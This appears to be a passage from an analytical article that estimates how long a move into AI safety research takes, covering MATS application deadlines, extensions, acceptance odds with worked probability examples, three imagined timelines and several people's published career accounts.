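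Advice over the next few years was similar for engineers and more cautious for everyone else. In *Ryan Carey on how to transition from being a software engineer*, Bye (2019) reported the views of Carey, a safety researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute. Carey thought that someone with a couple of years as a Google engineer and an interest in AI had a fair chance of getting a research engineering job at a top industry lab. Others could spend three months reproducing published papers, apply again, and repeat. He thought people who couldn't get an internship, a reasonably good machine-learning job or a place on a strong master's course should consider that research engineering might not work out for them.

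Rogers-Smith (2022), in *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment*, told strong software engineers to consider applying at once, because Anthropic was willing to teach them machine learning. He thought new graduates who wanted a PhD at a top university might first need a year or more as research assistants to build publications.

The figure closest to one to two years is also from 2022. *Levelling up in AI safety research engineering* divides the necessary skills into levels of 100 to 200 hours each, for a total of 700 to 1,400 hours. That is 16 to 32 months at ten hours a week, or about four to eight months of full-time study. The writer, who was not yet a research engineer, called the estimate very rough. It leaves out the time spent on applications, the fellowship and the job search.

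More recent advice still varies with the reader's background. *How to be an AI safety research engineer*, by a New Zealand practitioner whom BlueDot hired, advises people to expect about a year of study and job hunting and to make sure they can afford it. 80,000 Hours says in its career review, *AI safety technical research*, that it has seen exceptionally talented people move from other quantitative fields in less than a year, but warns that others may need several years to build their skills.

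The review also repeats a test from Google DeepMind's safety team, which said it would probably interview anyone who shared its interests and could reproduce a typical machine-learning paper in a few hundred hours, or two to three months of full-time work. AI agents can now do much of that work, so a reproduced paper is probably weaker evidence of a candidate's ability than it was when the team said this.

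Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours gave the most optimistic recent account in a 2026 interview segment titled "How to break into AI safety in three months". He said he had seen many people make dramatic career changes "in a matter of months", but he was talking about lawyers, policy specialists and operations staff as well as researchers. He also said that someone without any offers might spend one to two years learning a useful skill elsewhere. After that, they would presumably have to start applying again.

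### From the deadline to the first salary

The autumn 2026 MATS cohort ended on December 4, six months after its June 7 application deadline. Applicants spent nearly four of those months waiting for the program to start.

If a fellow then does a four-month extension, as the fellows of early 2024 did, and spends up to five months looking for work, they start a salaried job 10 to 15 months after the deadline. But MATS now offers extensions of 6 to 12 months, which make the wait longer.

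| Extension | Likely start of a first salaried job | Months after the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| None | December 2026 to May 2027 | 6–11 |
| 4 months | April to September 2027 | 10–15 |
| 6 months | June to November 2027 | 12–17 |
| 12 months | December 2027 to May 2028 | 18–23 |

The five months are an assumption, and the MATS follow-up of December 2024 suggests that some searches take longer. A search can also add no time, because fellows can apply for jobs during an extension and presumably leave early if they are hired.

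Stipends cover much of this wait, so the months before the fellowship and after the extension matter most to someone with rent to pay.

### Being turned down and trying again

MATS now runs three cohorts a year, so each rejection adds about four months, though the gap between deadlines can be longer. Applications for summer 2026 closed on January 18, 20 weeks before the autumn deadline. Reapplying takes little work, since MATS estimated that the autumn form took one to two hours.

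Of about 2,200 applicants to MATS for summer 2026, 569 had applied before. But most rejected applicants don't seem to reapply. About 2,280 people started an application for summer 2025, and roughly 2,180 of them didn't get in. Even if all 569 repeat applicants came from that group, only about a quarter of it reapplied a year later. Some of the others had probably found a job or another fellowship by then, and some must have given up.

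The chance of getting in eventually is easy to calculate if every attempt has the same chance of success, p, and the result of one attempt has no bearing on the next. The chance of failing once is 1 − p, so the chance of failing k times in a row is (1 − p)^k, and the chance of at least one offer is

1 − (1 − p)^k

At the summer 2026 acceptance rate of 5.7%, someone who applies three times has a 16% chance of an offer. A 50% chance would take 12 attempts, or four years of applying to every cohort. Applicants who reached the last stage had a 15.7% chance, which rises to 40% over three attempts if they reach that stage every time, though they can't be sure they will.

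Real attempts aren't independent, mainly because applicants differ. In a hypothetical pool of 100 applicants, 10 are strong and have a 39% chance each time, while the other 90 have a 2% chance. The average is 5.7%, as at MATS. If everyone who fails applies again, the average chance drops to 4.4% in the second round and 3.5% in the third, because more of the strong applicants have already got in. After three rounds, 13 of the 100 have a place, compared with 16 if attempts were independent. About eight of the 13 come from the 10 strong applicants, and about five come from the other 90.

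A rejection is therefore some evidence about which group an applicant belongs to. In this example, an applicant who knows nothing else starts with a 10% chance of being in the strong group, which falls to 6.5% after one rejection and 2.6% after three. One rejection changes little, but after three it would be sensible to ask what mentors aren't seeing in the application before sending it again unchanged.

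Hiring seems to work similarly. In *Experiences and learnings from both sides of the AI safety job market*, someone who had been both a candidate and an employer estimated that most technology companies working on AI safety get more than 100 applications per opening. Even a top-five candidate is more likely to be rejected than hired. But the writer found much less randomness than expected. If so, ten applications to similar employers give a candidate a much lower chance of an offer than ten independent tries would.

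An applicant's odds can change between attempts as they and their competitors improve. Neel Nanda wrote in *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher* (2025) that his fellows from six months earlier had been strikingly better than those from a year earlier. An applicant to his stream who learned nothing in those six months would probably have fallen behind, although average ratings across all MATS mentors were flat over a similar period.

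People who reapply to MATS do better than first-timers. In summer 2026, mentors ranked them more than twice as often. The final decisions seem to have widened this gap at least as much as the early stages of selection did, though MATS attributes most of it to the early stages. About 49% of returning applicants reached the final stage, compared with 31% of first-timers (1.6 times the rate). Mentors then ranked 26% of the returning finalists on the empirical track, compared with 15% of the new ones (1.8 times the rate).

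The returning finalists' composite scores were barely higher, averaging 2.51 compared with 2.44. Mentors must have seen something that the score didn't measure. Returning applicants may have chosen streams that suited them better, met a mentor in the meantime or done research elsewhere. Or perhaps they had nearly got in the first time. MATS can't tell, because the form recorded only whether someone had applied before, not when or how far they had got.

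Applying to several programs at once saves the most time, because it raises the chance of an offer without adding months. In 2025, a student called yeedrag applied to seven programs in about 61 hours. Yeedrag could reuse much of the text, and references and a coding score carried over from MATS to Astra. MATS rejected yeedrag, while SPAR, Astra and ERA made offers. Yet yeedrag estimates that ERA accepted about 1% of applicants and MATS 8%. Programs' decisions evidently differ a lot, even if they aren't independent.

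Some people do more than one fellowship. In Clay's alumni profiles, 12.4% had done an earlier fellowship, slightly more than the share who did another one afterwards. ERA alumni were the most likely to do another, so the program seems to serve partly as a way into others. Among MATS alumni, 15.1% had done a fellowship before it, more than twice the share who did one after. Some people were still in their fellowships when Clay collected the profiles, so the share who eventually do a second one must be higher. Joining the next MATS-style cohort would delay the end of training by about four months.

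### Three timelines

The table adds up the steps for three imaginary people, starting on the day each decides to move into the field. All three finish preparing just before applications close, but someone who misses a deadline could wait another four or five months.

| Months | Experienced machine-learning engineer | New graduate | Software developer new to machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | 2 | 4 | 16 |
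| One rejection | – | 4 | 4 |
| Deadline to end of fellowship | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Extension | – | 6 | 6 |
| Job search | 0–5 | 0–5 | 0–5 |
| **Total** | **8–13** | **20–25** | **32–37** |

The **experienced engineer** spends two months of evenings on an introductory course and a small safety project, gets into a fellowship at once and skips the extension. With a six-month extension, the total would be 14 to 19 months. Engineers like this can also apply for jobs from the first day, since employers accept a strong record in other fields in place of safety experience. A direct hire could cut the total to a few months.

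The **new graduate** has a technical degree and studies full-time for 700 hours, the low end of the 2022 estimate. A program rejects her first application, perhaps because she has no research to show. Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, concluded from his interview with Ryan Kidd that some tangible research output is effectively required to get into MATS. She spends the four months before the next deadline on a part-time mentored project and gets in with that work.

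The **career changer** needs the same 700 hours but keeps his job and studies ten hours a week, which takes 16 months. He also does a mentored project after his first rejection. If he quit his job to study full-time, he would need 20 to 25 months, like the graduate, but he would have to live on savings for nearly 12 months while he studied, got rejected and waited for the program to start. A commenter on *Stop Applying And Get To Work* advised saving enough to last at least six months longer than expected, and preferably a year longer, which for this plan means 18 months to two years of savings.

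Study time is the most uncertain part. *An outsider's roadmap into AI safety research* (2025), which a data scientist wrote one month into switching fields, estimates that people with a scientific background can refresh the mathematics in a couple of weeks, while beginners need six months or more. Someone who needs 1,400 hours instead of 700 would add four months of full-time study, or 16 months of evenings. A second rejection would add four months to any of the timelines, and a year-long extension would add six months to the last two.

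The timelines also describe only the people who succeed. At the average MATS acceptance rate, about one applicant in nine would have an offer after two attempts. Applying to other programs at the same time improves those odds, but many people who follow the new graduate's plan would still have no fellowship after a year.

### How long it took particular people

*How I made my career choices* describes its writer's move from a PhD in AI safety to research jobs, by way of MATS and its extension, as taking about a year and a half. The writer briefly led an independent research group before working at the Center on Long-Term Risk and then on Arcadia Impact's alignment team. This fits the 14 to 19 months for an experienced person who does an extension, but the writer was already studying AI safety at the start and so was further along than most newcomers.

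The slowest account also had the most ambitious plan. *My AI safety independent research engineer path so far* describes a software developer with several years of senior experience who, at the start of 2022, set aside about six months to become a research engineer at an AI company. The developer finished a machine-learning safety bootcamp with a stipend, then emigrated that summer after Russia invaded Ukraine. In 2023 they spent 453 hours on one AI Safety Camp project, which led to a NeurIPS workshop paper, though they thought the project should have stopped months earlier. They also took part in ARENA and MATS. They had some successes in 2024, including payment for a test written for the UK AI Security Institute, but were still independent afterward.

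The developer had a promising background and a reasonable plan by the standards of the 2018 and 2019 guides. The war and the move explain part of the delay. The developer also blames too much theory, English too weak for reading papers quickly, and projects that were too long. They would now recommend structured programs first, but they valued the result of the bounty, which took about three weeks of work, more than their time in MATS or ARENA.

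Another software engineer, with three to four years of experience and little machine learning, won a grant to study and then got into MATS. *Reflections on my first year of AI safety research* describes how the engineer felt they had achieved little in the program and switched from testing models to interpretability two weeks before GPT-4 came out in March 2023. They applied to MATS again, to work with Nanda, but eventually decided interpretability wasn't for them while they still had funding for it. Grants and a fellowship, rather than a salary, paid for most of that first year.

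Both engineers lost time by choosing the wrong kind of work, not through rejection, since they got into programs fairly early. None of the three timelines allows for that delay. Someone who changes research area after a first fellowship might well need a second.

Preparation can also take longer than the hours suggest. Liu's *Job diary* describes how a PhD student with heavily mathematical training joined a reading seminar on AI safety in the summer of 2024 and first did hands-on alignment research a year later, through a part-time mentoring program. *Deco's quick takes* describes how a developer of Apple apps went from a short bootcamp in Oxford to ARENA. Deco was often the weaker partner in pair programming because the others had postgraduate or professional experience of machine learning. A career changer without that background can get into a bootcamp and still need months of study afterwards.

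New graduates can spend a long time applying without any result. *Stop Applying And Get To Work* describes one who began a full-time move into the field in March 2025, spent about seven months mostly applying for jobs and fellowships, and found entry-level positions "practically impossible" for entry-level people to get. The graduate then stopped relying mainly on applications and began offering free help to existing projects, while living at a hotel that gives people in the field free or cheap room and board.

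This graduate was nine months in, well short of the 20 to 25 months in the table, so the account doesn't contradict it. Commenters disagreed about who can afford to follow the advice. Several pointed out that people with children or student debt can't work without pay. One had worked full-time on AI risk for five years without a salary and was content with that.

The quickest recent moves were into work other than alignment research. Philippon left a software engineering job expecting to need a few years to build skills and connections, but three months later had a job in AI policy, organizing international events from January 2024. Jim Chapman, an urban planning consultant with 30 years of leadership experience, took much longer after starting in 2023 at the age of 57. *From comfort zone to frontiers of impact* reports that by the end of 2024 he had spent about 740 hours on courses, conferences,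 meetings with around 140 people and 21 job applications. MATS hired him as operations director in June 2025.

Chapman's 740 hours are close to the 700 that the 2022 guide sets as the minimum for a research engineer, but he spent many of them meeting people instead of learning to code. His earlier career was also useful to MATS, which needed someone to run its operations. A newcomer to technical research usually has to learn the relevant skills first, so Todd's "matter of months" is more plausible for experienced managers and policy staff than for aspiring researchers.

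People who write about their career changes, like those who answer alumni surveys, are not typical of everyone who attempts one. Those who found a job quickly may not bother to write about it. Most of these accounts also begin before 2025, when fellowships were smaller and fewer people applied. None comes from an experienced machine-learning engineer who entered through a fellowship in the past two years, so the estimate of 8 to 13 months for such a person is based on fellowship schedules and what employers say they want.
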